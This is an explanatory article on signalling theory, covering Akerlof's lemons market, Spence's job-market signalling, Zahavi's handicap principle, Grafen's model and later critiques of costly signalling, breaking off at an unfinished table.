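# Costly signalling and why honest communication survives incentives to cheat

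## Why is honest communication hard to explain?

Signalling theory is the study of how one party can credibly tell another something that the other cannot observe. A job applicant knows more about their own ability than the employer does. A chick feels its own hunger, but its parent can judge that hunger only by the chick's begging. In both cases the informed party could gain by exaggerating. Researchers use the theory to explain why the other party still pays attention, and when it is right to do so.

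Economists and biologists came to the question largely separately in the 1970s, and both now use the signalling game to study it. In this mathematical model, an informed party makes a move, an uninformed party observes it and responds, and the response determines what each gets. Kreps and Sobel (1994), in *Signalling*, ranked its use in the study of markets among the most important applications of game theory to microeconomics. The same model applies to birds because its payoffs can be of any kind. *Explaining costly religious practices*, a paper on ritual, points out that a payoff can be money, satisfaction or reproductive success, and that the players can arrive at their strategies by learning, imitation or natural selection.

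### How claims lose their use

The owner of a used car has driven it for two years and knows whether it is sound, but a buyer has only an afternoon to inspect it. Suppose a sound car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner, a bad car is worth $4,000 to a buyer and $3,000 to its owner, and half of all cars are sound. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car ought to be sold. If buyers could see quality, sound cars might sell for $9,000 and bad ones for $3,500.

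Now suppose buyers cannot see a car's quality but owners can describe it. If buyers at first believe the claim "this car is sound", the owner of a bad car can make it and collect $9,000 instead of $3,500. The claim costs nothing, so all owners of bad cars make it. Half the cars described as sound are now bad, the average one is worth $7,000, and a buyer who still pays $9,000 loses $2,000 on average. Buyers therefore offer at most $7,000 for a car of unknown quality, and the owners of sound cars, who would rather keep them than take less than $8,000, withdraw. Only bad cars remain on sale, at $3,500 each, and buyers no longer believe the sellers, who all still claim their cars are sound.

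In the end, the liars get $3,500, the same as they would have gotten by telling the truth. The owners of sound cars and the people who would have bought from them are left worse off.

The economist Akerlof (1970) worked out the classic version in *The Market for "Lemons"*, where sellers make no claims and buyers judge by the average. Quality *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at *x*, and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*. At any price *p* up to 2, only owners who value their cars at *p* or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. The average car is then worth 1.5 × *p*/2, or three quarters of *p*, to a buyer, so nobody pays *p*. Lowering the price does not help, because the better cars still on offer then leave the market and the average falls in proportion. No trade takes place at any price, even though buyers value every car 50% more than its owner does.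 Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes both the cheated buyer's loss and the legitimate business that never happens.

Biologists met the same problem with reproductive success in place of money. The philosopher Fraser (2011), in *Costly signalling theories*, calls it the problem of reliability: "If everybody lies, nobody will listen." In the standard cases that Hurd (2010) describes in *Honest Signaling*, rivals display their strength before a fight, suitors show off to prospective mates, and young beg their parents for food. A weak fighter, a poor mate or a well-fed chick seems to put itself at a disadvantage by signalling honestly. But if every fighter displays enormous strength and every chick begs as if starving, receivers should evolve to ignore these signals.

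In the 1970s John Maynard Smith and colleagues made this argument precise for threats. Suppose that animals contesting food show how far they are prepared to fight, and that the less determined one gives way. An animal that always displays the highest determination, whatever its real state, will win many contests without fighting. Its strategy spreads, and once it is common enough, animals that ignore threats do better than animals that heed them. Many researchers accepted the conclusion that threats carry little information, and Peter Caryl's 1979 analysis of threat displays in birds, which found that few if any of the displays led to an attack more than half the time, seemed to support them. Hurd reports that reviewers in the early 2000s re-examined that conclusion and found that threats do predict escalation, consistently but weakly. Animals in conflict also threaten one another constantly,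 which would be odd if opponents ignored the threats.

### Types, interests and equilibria

In signalling games, the car's owner is the *signaller* and the buyer is the *receiver*. The signaller's *type*, which biologists often call *quality*, is the hidden fact of whether the car is sound or bad. There is a *conflict of interest* when some signallers gain from a response that harms the receiver. The conflict is partial on the used-car lot, because the owner of a sound car and the buyer both want the buyer to know the car is sound. Only the owner of a bad car wants the buyer to be wrong.

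Most real conflicts of interest are partial. In *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, Searcy and Nowicki (2005) sort animal signals by whether the parties' interests overlap (relatives), diverge (prospective mates) or oppose each other (rivals). Hurd adds that even rivals share a preference for settling the matter without injury. Complete conflict is harder to define than it looks. *Communication and Common Interest*, a modelling study, found that signals can carry information even when, for every type of signaller, signaller and receiver rank the receiver's possible actions in exactly opposite order.

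An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which neither the signaller nor the receiver gains by changing strategy alone. The concept distinguishes honesty that lasts from honesty that will break down once someone tries cheating. Three kinds of equilibrium recur, and the used-car example can illustrate each.

In a *separating equilibrium*, different types send different signals. Owners of sound cars say "sound", owners of bad cars say "bad", and buyers pay $9,000 or $3,500 accordingly. If claims are free and buyers believe them, this arrangement is not an equilibrium, because any owner of a bad car can gain $5,500 by saying "sound". It would become one if a false claim cost the owner more than that.

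In a *pooling equilibrium*, all types send the same signal, so the receiver learns nothing from it. The collapse ends in such an equilibrium. Every owner says "sound", buyers offer $3,500 regardless, and the sound cars go unsold. Pooling does not always prevent trade. If nine in ten cars were sound, the average car would be worth $9,400, and buyers could pay $9,000 for any of them, whatever the owner said.

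In a *hybrid equilibrium* the signals of different types overlap because some types randomise. One such equilibrium arises in the earlier market, where half the cars are sound, if a buyer who distrusts a claim walks away instead of haggling. Every owner of a sound car says "sound". One in five owners of bad cars says it too, and the rest admit the truth and take $3,500. Buyers pay $9,000 for one in twelve of the cars described as sound and walk away from the others. Five in six of the cars described as sound are sound, so a purchase brings a gain of $1,000 five times in six and a loss of $5,000 one time in six. These cancel, so the buyer is indifferent between buying and walking away. The owner of a bad car is also indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Lying gives a one-in-twelve chance of $9,000 and otherwise leaves the owner with a car worth $3,000, for an average of $3,500,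 the same as telling the truth.

The claim now helps a little, raising the chance that a car is sound from one half to five sixths, but most sound cars still go unsold. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, describe the same balance between a parent and its young, where the signal has a small cost. If only needy offspring signal, the parent benefits from feeding those that do. Healthy offspring then benefit from signalling too. Once they all signal, the parent does better to stop feeding, and signalling is no longer worth its cost. These incentives balance at a point where some healthy offspring signal and some parents feed those that signal.

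### Signals, cues and manipulation

Buyers can learn about a car from the rust under its doors as well as from what the owner says, though no owner put the rust there to inform them. Biologists use the term *cue* for a feature that informs an observer but did not evolve, and was not chosen, to do so. A *signal* exists because of its effect on the observer. The definition by Maynard Smith and David Harper (2003), which Billings and Blumstein (2019) compare with several others, also requires that the receiver's response has evolved. By these definitions, the rustle of a mouse in the grass is a cue to an owl, and so is human sweat to a mosquito.

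A single feature can be partly a signal and partly not. In Searcy and Nowicki's example, a bird's tail evolved for flight and is not a signal, but any extra length beyond what is best for flight is a signal if it is there to impress. Similarly, a car's mileage reading starts out as a cue, but once buyers act on it, a dishonest owner has a reason to wind it back. The puzzle of honesty applies to signals because a person or natural selection has shaped them for their effect on an audience.

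In *Animal Signals: Information or Manipulation?* (1978), Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that an animal signals in order to get another animal to do something that benefits the signaller. Natural selection, they reasoned, favours whatever helps the individual that acts, so cooperation needs a special explanation and nobody should assume it. Whether the signal informs anyone did not matter to their account, and they thought it "probably better to abandon the concept of information altogether". They were attacking what they took to be the standard view among students of animal behaviour, that signaller and receiver cooperate and both profit from clear and informative signals. Robert Hinde, speaking for the older school, protested that this was a straw man.

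This account of why signallers signal has lasted well. It fits the owner of the bad car, and it also fits the owner of the sound car, who tells the truth but is still speaking to get $9,000. But it leaves out the receiver. Searcy and Nowicki argue that if a signal on average contains nothing useful to receivers, selection will favour receivers that ignore it, and the signaller then no longer benefits from sending it. A signalling system can therefore persist only if receivers do better, on average, by responding than by not responding.

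In 1984 Dawkins and Krebs themselves moved some way towards this, describing communication as the joint product of manipulation by signallers and "mind-reading" by receivers, each evolving in response to the other. Noble, in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, summarises their prediction that conflict should lead to an arms race between pushy signallers and sceptical receivers, with ever costlier signals, while shared interests should produce low-cost "conspiratorial whispers". Hurd thinks the pattern has too many exceptions to be a rule. Poisonous prey and their predators have little conflict of interest, since neither gains if the predator takes a bite, yet the prey's warning colours are among the gaudiest of all signals.

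The requirement that receivers gain on average has limits. Searcy and Nowicki (2019), in *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception*, allow that an uninformative signal may work for a time by exploiting a bias in the receiver's senses. Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002) doubt that researchers should be looking for stable end-points at all. They see the strategies of signallers and receivers as temporary stages in a continuing race, especially among humans, whose culture produces new tricks much faster than genes can. If they are right, receivers in any signalling system may be losing at the time it is studied, although those who keep losing have every reason to change.

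### What "honest" means

In signalling theory, a signal is *honest* if it varies with the signaller's type closely enough for the receiver to gain by responding to it. This is a statistical relation and, unlike honesty in ordinary speech, does not require any intention to tell the truth. For example, male frogs with deeper croaks tend to be larger. If females benefit from mating with large males, the croak is honest as long as the correlation is strong enough that females who respond to it do better on average than those who do not.

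The correlation does not have to be perfect. Biologists speak of signals that are "honest on average", and Hurd explains the idea with money. If 5% of all $20 bills in a city are counterfeit, people will still accept $20 bills, but they will value each one at $19.

Searcy and Nowicki also define deception without referring to the signaller's mental state. A signaller deceives when a receiver responds in a way that would benefit the receiver if the condition that usually accompanies the signal held, that condition does not hold, and the signaller benefits from the response. The last requirement separates deceit from error. A bird that gives an alarm call because it mistook a leaf for a hawk has made an error, whereas one that calls when no hawk is near and then eats the food its companions leave behind has deceived them. The costs and benefits are the same whether or not the bird has any notion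 of what its companions believe.

Hurd cites studies in which about half of all alarm calls were false in this way, and the flock still took cover. That makes sense if a bird that ignores a real hawk dies, while one that heeds a false alarm loses only a mouthful of food. A signalling system can therefore contain a lot of deceit and still be honest on average. Hurd doubts that "deceived" is the right word for birds whose response matches the odds so well, and prefers to call such signals ambiguous. The disagreement is partly about words, but it has a practical side, because counting lies is not enough to tell whether a signal is worth heeding. That also depends on how much harm comes from ignoring a true signal and how much from heeding a false one.

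The literature offers four main explanations of what could stop the owner of a bad car from claiming that it is sound. The signal may carry a *differential cost*, so that sending it costs the owner of a bad car more than the owner of a good one. The most famous and most disputed related idea is the zoologist Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle, the claim that signals are reliable because they are costly or wasteful. The parties may have enough *shared interest* that lying would not benefit the signaller, as when the seller is the buyer's sister. The signaller may offer *evidence that can be checked*, such as an hour with an independent mechanic, or a signal may be physically tied to the type it shows, as a toad's deep croak is to its size. Finally, the buyer may *detect and punish* the lie by refusing to deal with the seller again, warning others, or suing.

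## How can the cost of a signal keep it honest?

Buyers on the used-car lot could believe the claim "this car is sound" if making it cost owners of bad cars more than the $5,500 they would gain by lying, and owners of sound cars less than the $1,000 they would gain from a sale. Talk does not have costs like these, but other actions may. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, argued that schooling has such costs, and within a few years Zahavi made a similar argument about the peacock's tail.

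### Schooling as a signal

An employer usually cannot tell how productive an applicant will be, and may need months after hiring to find out. Spence imagined two types of applicant. A low type produces 1 and a high type produces 2, in the same units as wages, and the employer pays people what it expects them to produce. Applicants choose a level of schooling, which the employer can see. Schooling adds nothing to productivity in this model, but it takes time, effort and money. Spence assumed that low types find it harder, so *y* units of schooling cost a low type *y* and a high type *y*/2.

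Suppose the employer believes that people with at least level *k* of schooling are high types and that everyone else is a low type. The employer then pays a wage of 2 to anyone with *k* or more and 1 to everyone else. Schooling raises the wage only by reaching *k*, so every applicant chooses either none or exactly *k*.

Reaching the required level of schooling, *k*, raises the wage by 1. It costs a low type *k* and a high type *k*/2, so it is worthwhile for a low type only if *k* is below 1 and for a high type only if *k* is below 2. If *k* is between 1 and 2, high types get the schooling, low types don't, and the employer is right about both. Spence described hiring as a loop in which employers' beliefs set wages, wages determine who gets schooling, and the performance of new workers confirms or corrects the beliefs. An equilibrium is a set of beliefs that the loop keeps confirming. Students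 don't need to think of themselves as signalling, because they only have to compare the cost of schooling with the raise it brings.

If the required level of schooling is 1.5, a high type spends 0.75 to earn 2 and keeps 1.25, which is better than the 1 available without schooling. A low type would have to spend 1.5 for the same wage and would keep 0.5. The 0.75 that honest signallers pay is the *equilibrium cost* of the signal. The 1.5 is the *cost of cheating*, which nobody pays in equilibrium because it is high enough to deter low types.

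### Why an equal cost cannot separate the types

A graph can show the condition, with schooling on the horizontal axis and its total cost on the vertical axis. Each type's cost is a straight line rising from zero, and the high type's line is half as steep as the low type's. A horizontal line at a height of 1 marks the rise in wage. The low type's cost line crosses it at 1 unit of schooling and the high type's crosses it at 2. Between these two crossings, schooling costs a low type more than the rise in wage and a high type less.

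If schooling cost both types the same amount, *y*, everyone would meet a requirement below 1 and nobody would meet a requirement above 1. Raising the cost for everyone would lower this threshold, but it would still be the same for both types. People who face the same wages and costs have the same reasons to go to school, so employers cannot tell from their schooling which of them is more productive.

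The general condition is *differential cost*, which means that raising the signal must cost a low type more than it costs a high type. Economists call this condition *single crossing* because a low type's indifference curve and a high type's indifference curve cross only once. Each curve shows the combinations of signal and wage that a person of that type likes equally well.

How much honest signallers have to spend depends on the ratio of the two types' costs. Suppose a unit of schooling costs a low type *c* and a high type *d*, and being taken for a high type is worth 1. Low types stay away if the requirement is above 1/*c*, and meeting a requirement of 1/*c* costs a high type *d*/*c*. In Spence's example this is a half. If schooling cost high types a tenth of what it cost low types, they would have to spend only 0.1. Making schooling ten times as expensive for everyone wouldn't change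 what high types spend, because a tenth as much schooling would be enough to keep low types away.

In the model, a signal must cost high types less than low types to separate them, but this difference does not guarantee separation. Spence considered schooling available only in amounts of 1 or 3 units. Three units cost a high type 1.5, more than the extra wage of 1. One unit costs a low type exactly the extra wage, which is not enough to rule out cheating. The cost difference can also hold for one job and fail for another, since people who find a course of study easy may be good at research but no better than anyone else at sales.

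### Many equilibria and wasted effort

Every required level of schooling between 1 and 2 gives a separating equilibrium, so there are infinitely many, all equally informative. A requirement of 1.9 identifies exactly the same people as a requirement of 1.1. The extra schooling improves the sorting "not one bit", in Spence's words, but it raises each high type's cost from 0.55 to 0.95.

An expensive schooling requirement can last because nobody tests it. If employers demand 1.9 units, no applicant stops at 1.5, so employers never discover that someone with 1.5 units can be a high type. Spence applied this idea to men and women with the same mix of abilities and the same schooling costs. Even without prejudice, employers who judge the sexes separately might require 1.1 units of men and 1.9 of women. After schooling costs, high-type men would be left with 1.45 and high-type women with 1.05, and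 every hire would confirm what employers believed about each group.

Signalling can also leave everyone worse off. Without it, employers would pay all applicants the average product, which is 1.7 if 70% of applicants are high types. With it, low types get 1, and high types get at most 1.5 after the cost of schooling. They get 1.5 when the schooling requirement is 1, the level at which low types are indifferent between cheating and not. Total output is the same in both cases, but schooling costs an average of 0.35 per applicant. A high type still would not gain by dropping out, because employers would assume the dropout was a low type and pay 1.

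High types lose from signalling when the requirement is more than twice the proportion of low types. At a requirement of 1, they lose whenever they are more than half the applicants. If they are only 20%, the average wage without signalling would be 1.2, so they gain at a requirement of 1 but lose at 1.9. The requirement does not depend on the proportion of low types. Even if only one applicant in a hundred were a low type, the other ninety-nine would each have to spend at least 0.5 to avoid being mistaken for that one.

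In reality, schooling may make people more productive, and putting the right people in the right jobs has a value that Spence's example leaves out, so he did not conclude that schooling is useless. He argued that how much of the spending is wasted depends on what else could sort people. If a cheap test worked as well, most of the spending on schooling as a signal would be hard to defend.

A signal can be expensive without being informative, as in some of Spence's equilibria. Suppose employers assume that anyone without a degree is a low type, and pay everyone with a degree the average product. If 70% of applicants are high types, a degree raises the wage from 1 to 1.7. Both types will buy one as long as it costs low types less than 0.7, so employers can't use it to tell them apart. This pooling equilibrium can hold even if schooling costs both types the same.

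Economists have tried to narrow down the equilibria by asking what an employer should infer from a level of schooling that nobody currently chooses. Suppose the requirement is 1.9 and someone turns up with 1.5. A low type could not have gained from this even at the high wage, since 2 minus 1.5 is less than the 1 they would get without schooling. A high type could have gained. The employer should therefore conclude that the applicant is a high type and pay the high wage, so high types no longer need 1.9. In-Koo Cho and David Kreps developed this kind of argument in 1987. It leads to the separating equilibrium with the least schooling, known as the Riley outcome.

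The argument assumes that employers reason about choices they have never seen. People who learn by trial and error may not reach the same outcome. Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, ran several standard learning algorithms on small signalling games. The algorithms reliably settled on equilibria in which each side would strictly lose by changing its behaviour. In some games these were pooling equilibria, so learning from payoffs does not by itself make signals informative.

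### Zahavi's handicap

Darwin explained the peacock's tail by saying that peahens preferred it, but he could not say why they did. The geneticist Ronald Fisher suggested in 1930 that a preference, once common, could sustain itself, because females who chose showy males would have showy sons whom other females would choose. Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, doubted this. Females can judge males by several features at once, and he thought that those who kept choosing males by a feature that no longer correlated with quality would get worse mates than those who ignored it.

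He proposed that the tail attracts females because it is a burden. Long, bright plumes make a male easier for predators to see and catch, so a male who has survived with them has passed a test. Imagine 100 young males, half strong and half weak. With ordinary tails, 45 of the strong and 30 of the weak live to the breeding season, so 60% of the survivors are strong. With long tails, 40 of the strong and only 10 of the weak survive, and the proportion rises to 80%. A female who picks a long-tailed survivor therefore has a better chance of a strong mate.

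Zahavi acknowledged that this has disadvantages for both sexes. Males spend time and energy and take risks, while females get mates with less to give and sons who inherit the burden. A female would do better with an equally good male who had no such tail, but she could not identify him. Zahavi called the general idea the handicap principle and extended it to warblers that sing in the open and to birds that defend larger territories than they seem to need. He presented these as possible interpretations that would need testing.

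Most early critics thought the handicap principle could not work. John Maynard Smith pointed out in 1976 that a choosy female's young inherit the handicap along with the good genes, and that the harm from the handicap might cancel the benefit of the genes. Penn and Számadó (2019) review the mathematical models that followed in *The Handicap Principle*. In the first, by G. W. F. Davis and Peter O'Donald, any advantage to choosy females soon disappeared. The principle also failed in Maynard Smith's model, where daughters inherited their father's quality but not his ornament. Dawkins objected that if selection favoured handicaps as such, it should produce males with one leg and one eye.

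In Spence's market, low types consider the cost and decide not to signal. In the models of Zahavi's first proposal, however, males cannot adjust the ornament to their own strength. A male grows it or does not, whatever his condition, and the ornament acts as a test because weak males that have it die more often.

*The Cost of Honesty*, Zahavi's three-page reply to his critics (1977), changed this. Zahavi noted that young or weak deer often grow small antlers or none, so the size of a handicap seems to depend on the animal's condition. He thought it reasonable to assume that a handicap of the same size also harms high-quality males less. A male who grew a larger handicap than his condition could support would suffer for it, and as long as males stayed within that limit, the cost of honest advertisement could be very small. This is the same idea as Spence's differential cost, except that the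 cost is to survival rather than in money.

Most biologists took more than a decade to accept the handicap principle. Nadav Nur and Oren Hasson used graphs in 1984 to show that the best level of display could rise with a male's condition, but they did not work out whether the whole system of males and females would be stable. Mark Kirkpatrick concluded in 1986 that the handicap mechanism does not work, and Andrew Pomiankowski replied a year later that it sometimes does. Opinion turned in favour of the principle with Grafen's *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (1990).

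### Grafen's model

In Grafen's model, each male has a true quality *q*, which females cannot see, and chooses a level of advertising *a*, which they can. Females use *a* to form an estimate *p* of his quality. They do best when *p* equals *q*, but every male benefits from a higher *p*. "Chooses" here means only that natural selection can shape how much males of each quality advertise.

Grafen illustrated the model with a simple formula for a male's fitness:

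fitness = *p*^*r* × *q*^*a*

The first part is the number of matings the male gets if he survives. The constant *r* measures how much females' judgement matters. With *r* = 3, the effect is roughly the same as if each female chose the best of four males. The second part is his chance of survival. His quality, *q*, is a number between 0 and 1, and raising it to the power *a* is like making him take the same test *a* times, with a chance *q* of surviving each time.

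Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(fitness) = *r* ln *p* + *a* ln *q*

Because *q* is below 1, ln *q* is negative, and each extra unit of advertising costs a male −ln *q*, which is 1.61 at quality 0.2 and 0.92 at quality 0.4. The benefit of a better estimate, *r* ln *p*, is the same for both males. In this form the example has the same structure as the job market, with a common reward and a lower cost per unit for better types.

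To find the equilibrium, let *P*(*a*) be the quality that females infer from advertising level *a*. A male should keep advertising more until the gain from a little extra just equals its cost:

*r* *P*′(*a*)/*P*(*a*) = −ln *q*

Here *P*′(*a*) is the rate at which the estimate rises with advertising. In equilibrium females must also be right, because if they were not, those who read the signal differently would do better. So *q* equals *P*(*a*), and the condition becomes:

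*r* *P*′(*a*)/*P*(*a*) = −ln *P*(*a*)

Write *L* for −ln *P*(*a*), which is the cost per unit of advertising to the male that females expect to find at level *a*. The left-hand side is then −*r* times the rate at which *L* changes, so *L* falls at a rate of *L*/*r*. A quantity that shrinks in proportion to its own size declines exponentially:

*L*(*a*) = *L*(*a*0) × e^(−(*a* − *a*0)/*r*)

The remaining step is to find where the curve starts. Let *q*0 be the quality of the worst male and *a*0 the lowest possible level of advertising. The worst male should advertise at *a*0, since females already rank him last and he has nothing to gain by paying more. This makes *L*(*a*0) equal to −ln *q*0. Putting −ln *q* for *L*(*a*) and solving for *a* gives the level for every male:

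*a* = *a*0 − *r* ln(ln *q* / ln *q*0)

Take *a*0 = 2, *q*0 = 0.2 and *r* = 3. For a male of quality 0.4, ln 0.4 divided by ln 0.2 is 0.569, and the logarithm of that is −0.563. Multiplying by −3 and adding 2 gives an advertising level of 3.69. (Grafen's own graphs start from a minimum of 1. Starting from 2 adds 1 to every male's level and does not change which level is best for him.)

### Why the weak male does not copy

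Suppose a male of quality 0.2 raises his advertising from 2 to 3.69, so that females take him for a male of quality 0.4. If he survives, he gets eight times as many matings, because matings rise with the cube of the quality females estimate, and that estimate has doubled. But his chance of survival drops about fifteenfold, from 4% to about 0.26%, so his fitness falls by roughly half.

The male of quality 0.4 gets the same eightfold increase in matings. His survival falls less than fivefold, from 16% to 3.4%, so he gains by advertising more. The table gives the fitness of three males at each of three levels of advertising, multiplied by 10,000.

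| True quality | Level 2.00 (judged 0.2) | Level 3.69 (judged 0.4) | Level 5.44 (judged 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | **3.2** | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 12.8 | **21.8** | 14.7 |
| 0.6 | 28.8 | 97.2 | **134.0** |

Each male does best at the advertising level that reveals his true quality. Given the females' rule, the net gain from a little more advertising is ln *q* − ln *P*(*a*), where *q* is his true quality and *P*(*a*) is the quality females infer from his advertising level *a*. The gain is positive while females underrate him and negative once they overrate him, so he stops where their estimate is correct.

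Fixing the starting point of the curve deals with the problem of multiple equilibria that Spence found. If females believed that any male advertising below level 3 was worthless, the worst males might have to start at 3, and all the others would have to advertise more too. Grafen ruled this out by supposing that females make small errors of perception. They would then mistake a male just below the lowest level in use for one at that level, so the worst males could cut back without being judged any worse, until they reached the minimum. This selects the equilibrium with the least advertising, which corresponds to the Riley outcome in the job market. Grafen admitted that real females might have no settled response to displays they rarely see, which would give signalling systems a "whimsical and episodic nature".

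### What the model predicts about cost

How much males advertise depends heavily on the quality of the worst male. Each male must advertise enough that males slightly worse than himself would lose by copying him, and they must in turn deter the males below them. If the worst male has a quality of 0.01 instead of 0.2, a male of quality 0.4 has to advertise at 6.84, and his chance of survival falls from 3.4% to 0.2%. Males also have to advertise more when females are fussier, which is represented by a higher *r*.

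In the example where the worst male has a quality of 0.2, he survives 4% of the time, a male of quality 0.4 survives 3.4% of the time, and a male of quality 0.6 survives 6.2% of the time. Their fitness still rises steadily with quality. A biologist who only compared males with large and small ornaments could therefore find that survival rises or falls with ornament size, and neither result would show whether the ornament is costly. Grafen suggested altering the displays of individual animals and measuring how they then fare.

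Grafen also took up Maynard Smith's worry that females share the cost of the handicap. In a second model, females judge a male by his chance of survival after accounting for the harm his advertising does to it. Honest signalling is still stable, but males advertise less. With the same numbers, the male of quality 0.4 advertises at 3.05 instead of 3.69. This model leaves out genetics, which he treated in a companion paper.

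Grafen's most ambitious result works backwards from a stable system in which better males advertise more and every male benefits from a higher estimate of his quality. Females must be reading the signal correctly, or they would change how they read it. Extra advertising must be costly, or every male would do more of it. The cost, relative to the benefit of a higher estimate, must also be lower for better males, or they would not gain by advertising more than the rest. The result applies only where signallers want receivers to overrate them. Worker bees that share all their interests have no reason to exaggerate the temperature of the hive, so their signals need not be costly.

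The same reasoning could explain why red deer roar at rivals, why nestlings beg loudly and why antelopes leap high in front of a lion instead of running away. The lost speed puts a weak antelope in more danger than a strong one. Grafen said that this reasoning makes such explanations coherent, but that only fieldwork can show whether they are true. He was less cautious about the principle itself, concluding that signalling between parties with conflicting interests always involves waste and that Zahavi had been right. Penn and Számadó reject this reading of the mathematics.

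## Must an honest signal be costly to the honest?

A guarantee on a used car suggests that honest signalling between parties with conflicting interests can occur without waste, although Grafen concluded that it always involves some. Suppose an owner can promise in writing to pay for any repairs the car needs to run like a sound one. A sound car needs none, so the promise costs its owner nothing. The owner of a bad car would gain $5,500 by selling it as sound, but would then have to pay $6,000 for repairs. Only owners of sound cars therefore give the guarantee, so buyers can trust it.

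At equilibrium this signal costs nothing, while cheating would cost $6,000. Honest signallers can also make a profit. If a local garage pays $200 to every owner who gives the guarantee and displays the garage's name, the owner of a sound car is $200 better off before selling anything. The owner of a bad car would still lose $5,800 to gain $5,500.

The biologist Peter Hurd worked out the general conditions in 1995, for games with two types and two signals. Let *V* be what a signaller gains if the receiver takes it for a high type, and *C* the extra cost of sending the signal instead of staying silent. Signals separate the types if

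*C*(low) > *V*(low) and *C*(high) < *V*(high)

and if the receiver gains by treating the two types differently. In the car example, *V* is $5,500 for the owner of a bad car and $1,000 for the owner of a sound one. Nothing in the conditions requires *C*(high) to be above zero.

An honest signal must be costly to honest signallers if something ties their cost to the cheats' cost. If the signal costs both types the same, for example, that cost must be higher than *V*(low) to deter cheats, and honest signallers bear it too. An equal cost can separate the types only if high types gain more than low types from a favourable response, which biologists call a *differential benefit*. A worm is worth more to a starving chick than to a well-fed one, so loud begging may be worthwhile only for the starving chick, even if it tires both equally. In Spence's job market the wage was worth the same to everyone,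 so an equal cost could not separate the types.

### Blue jays that paid to signal

Polnaszek and Stephens, in *Why not lie?*, tested the effect of signal cost on pairs of trained blue jays in adjacent cages. Red lights that only the sender could see showed whether the state for that trial was "true" or "false". The sender hopped onto one of two perches, and the receiver saw which one before choosing a perch of its own. The receiver got food if its choice matched the state. In some trials the sender also got food when the receiver was right. In others the sender did better if the receiver acted as though the state were "true", whatever the lights showed. The experimenters increased the cost of signalling by making the sender fly back and forth before it could use the signalling perch.

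When the birds' interests matched, senders were honest at every level of signal cost. When their interests conflicted, senders often deceived if the cost was low, and much less often if it was high. Polnaszek and Stephens took this as evidence for the handicap principle.

Számadó and Penn, in *Why does costly signalling evolve?*, praised the experiment but disputed that conclusion. The flights cost the sender the same in both states, so that cost had to be more than a favourable response was worth in the "false" state and less than it was worth in the "true" one. Honest birds bore a cost because the experimenters had designed the game that way. According to Számadó and Penn, imposing the cost only in the "false" state would also have kept the birds honest, at no cost to honest signallers. They also pointed out that the receivers could not see the flights, although Zahavi had assumed that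 a signal's cost must be visible to convince anyone. The experiment still shows that a cost can deter cheating, and that it is not needed for this when nobody wants to cheat. Polnaszek and Stephens replied in *Why are signals reliable?* (2015) that costs can be necessary for honesty, but not in all circumstances.

### The case against the handicap principle

Hurd's game has only two types, so signalling can be free for one and prohibitively costly for the other. In Grafen's model quality varies continuously, so for every male there is a slightly worse one who would benefit from passing for him. In *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (2001), Michael Lachmann, Számadó and Carl Bergstrom found that continuous games have infinitely many honest equilibria, and that in some of them honest signallers incur almost no cost.

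On a graph of one male's cost against his level of display, the curve must be steep enough at his honest level that displaying slightly more would add more cost than benefit. Below that level, the curve can be almost flat. If it turns sharply upwards only just before the honest level, his total cost is very small, but he would still lose by exaggerating. A better male's curve turns upwards at a slightly higher level of display. In Grafen's example, by contrast, each unit of display cuts a male's chance of survival by the same proportion, so the cost builds up from the first unit.

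The biologist Thomas Getty objected to the word "handicap" in *Sexually selected signals are not similar to sports handicaps* (2006). A handicap in sport evens out a contest by burdening the stronger competitor. In Grafen's model, stronger males display more and still do better than weak males, because they gain more from each unit of display. Getty proposed sending the handicap principle into "an honourable retirement" and treating display like any other use of an animal's limited resources. Biologists could then study how display affects survival and reproduction without trying to isolate a special cost of signalling.

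Penn and Számadó argued in their review that Zahavi had proposed two ideas that most people mistook for one. The first was that animals evolve signals because the signals are wasteful. Zahavi attributed this to a special process, "signal selection", which favoured waste where ordinary natural selection favoured efficiency, but he never explained how it worked. The second, from his 1977 reply to critics, was that males display only as much as their condition allows. Penn and Számadó think Grafen's model supports only the second idea.

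Grafen wrote of the signal in his model, "The signal is selected because it reduces the fitness of its bearer." This is hard to reconcile with his own numbers, in which every male but the worst has higher fitness when he advertises at his equilibrium level than at the minimum. Selection therefore favours the display even though it reduces survival.

Penn and Számadó make a similar point about the economist Thorstein Veblen, who argued in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* that the rich buy luxuries to prove they can afford to waste money. They ask why the rich would not show their wealth by buying useful things that poorer people also could not afford.

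### What honest signallers pay and what stops them exaggerating

In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) found a general solution for games in which signallers ask for some amount of a resource. They started from the honest outcome and worked backwards to the costs that would produce it.

Take a chick that begs for an amount of food *z*, and a parent who gives what the chick asks for. Given the chick's real need, *q*, the best amount for the parent to give is *ẑ*. The food brings the chick a benefit *B*, which is still rising at *ẑ*, so the chick would like more. The *trade-off function*, *T*, covers everything else that begging for *z* does to the chick, such as tiring it or attracting predators. The chick's fitness is *B* + *T*. For its best request to be exactly *ẑ*, *T* must have this form:

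*T* = *D*(*q*) − *B*′ × (*z* − *ẑ*) − (½*B*″ + *ε*) × (*z* − *ẑ*)² + …

*B*′ is the slope of the benefit at *ẑ*, *B*″ is the rate at which that slope changes, and *ε* is any positive number. The term with *B*′ cancels the extra benefit of asking for slightly more. The squared term ensures that *ẑ* is a peak in the chick's fitness. The remaining terms, represented by the dots, can be anything.

When the chick is honest, *z* equals *ẑ* and only *D*(*q*) is left. This is the cost of honest signalling to the chick if *D* is negative, or the benefit if *D* is positive. Adding a constant shifts the chick's fitness by the same amount for every request, so it doesn't affect which request is best.

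Suppose each gram of food is worth 10 to the chick, the parent does best to give 3 grams, and *ε* is 1. The table shows the chick's fitness for three requests and three values of *D*.

| Request | Benefit of food | *T* without *D* | Fitness if *D* = −5 | Fitness if *D* = 0 | Fitness if *D* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
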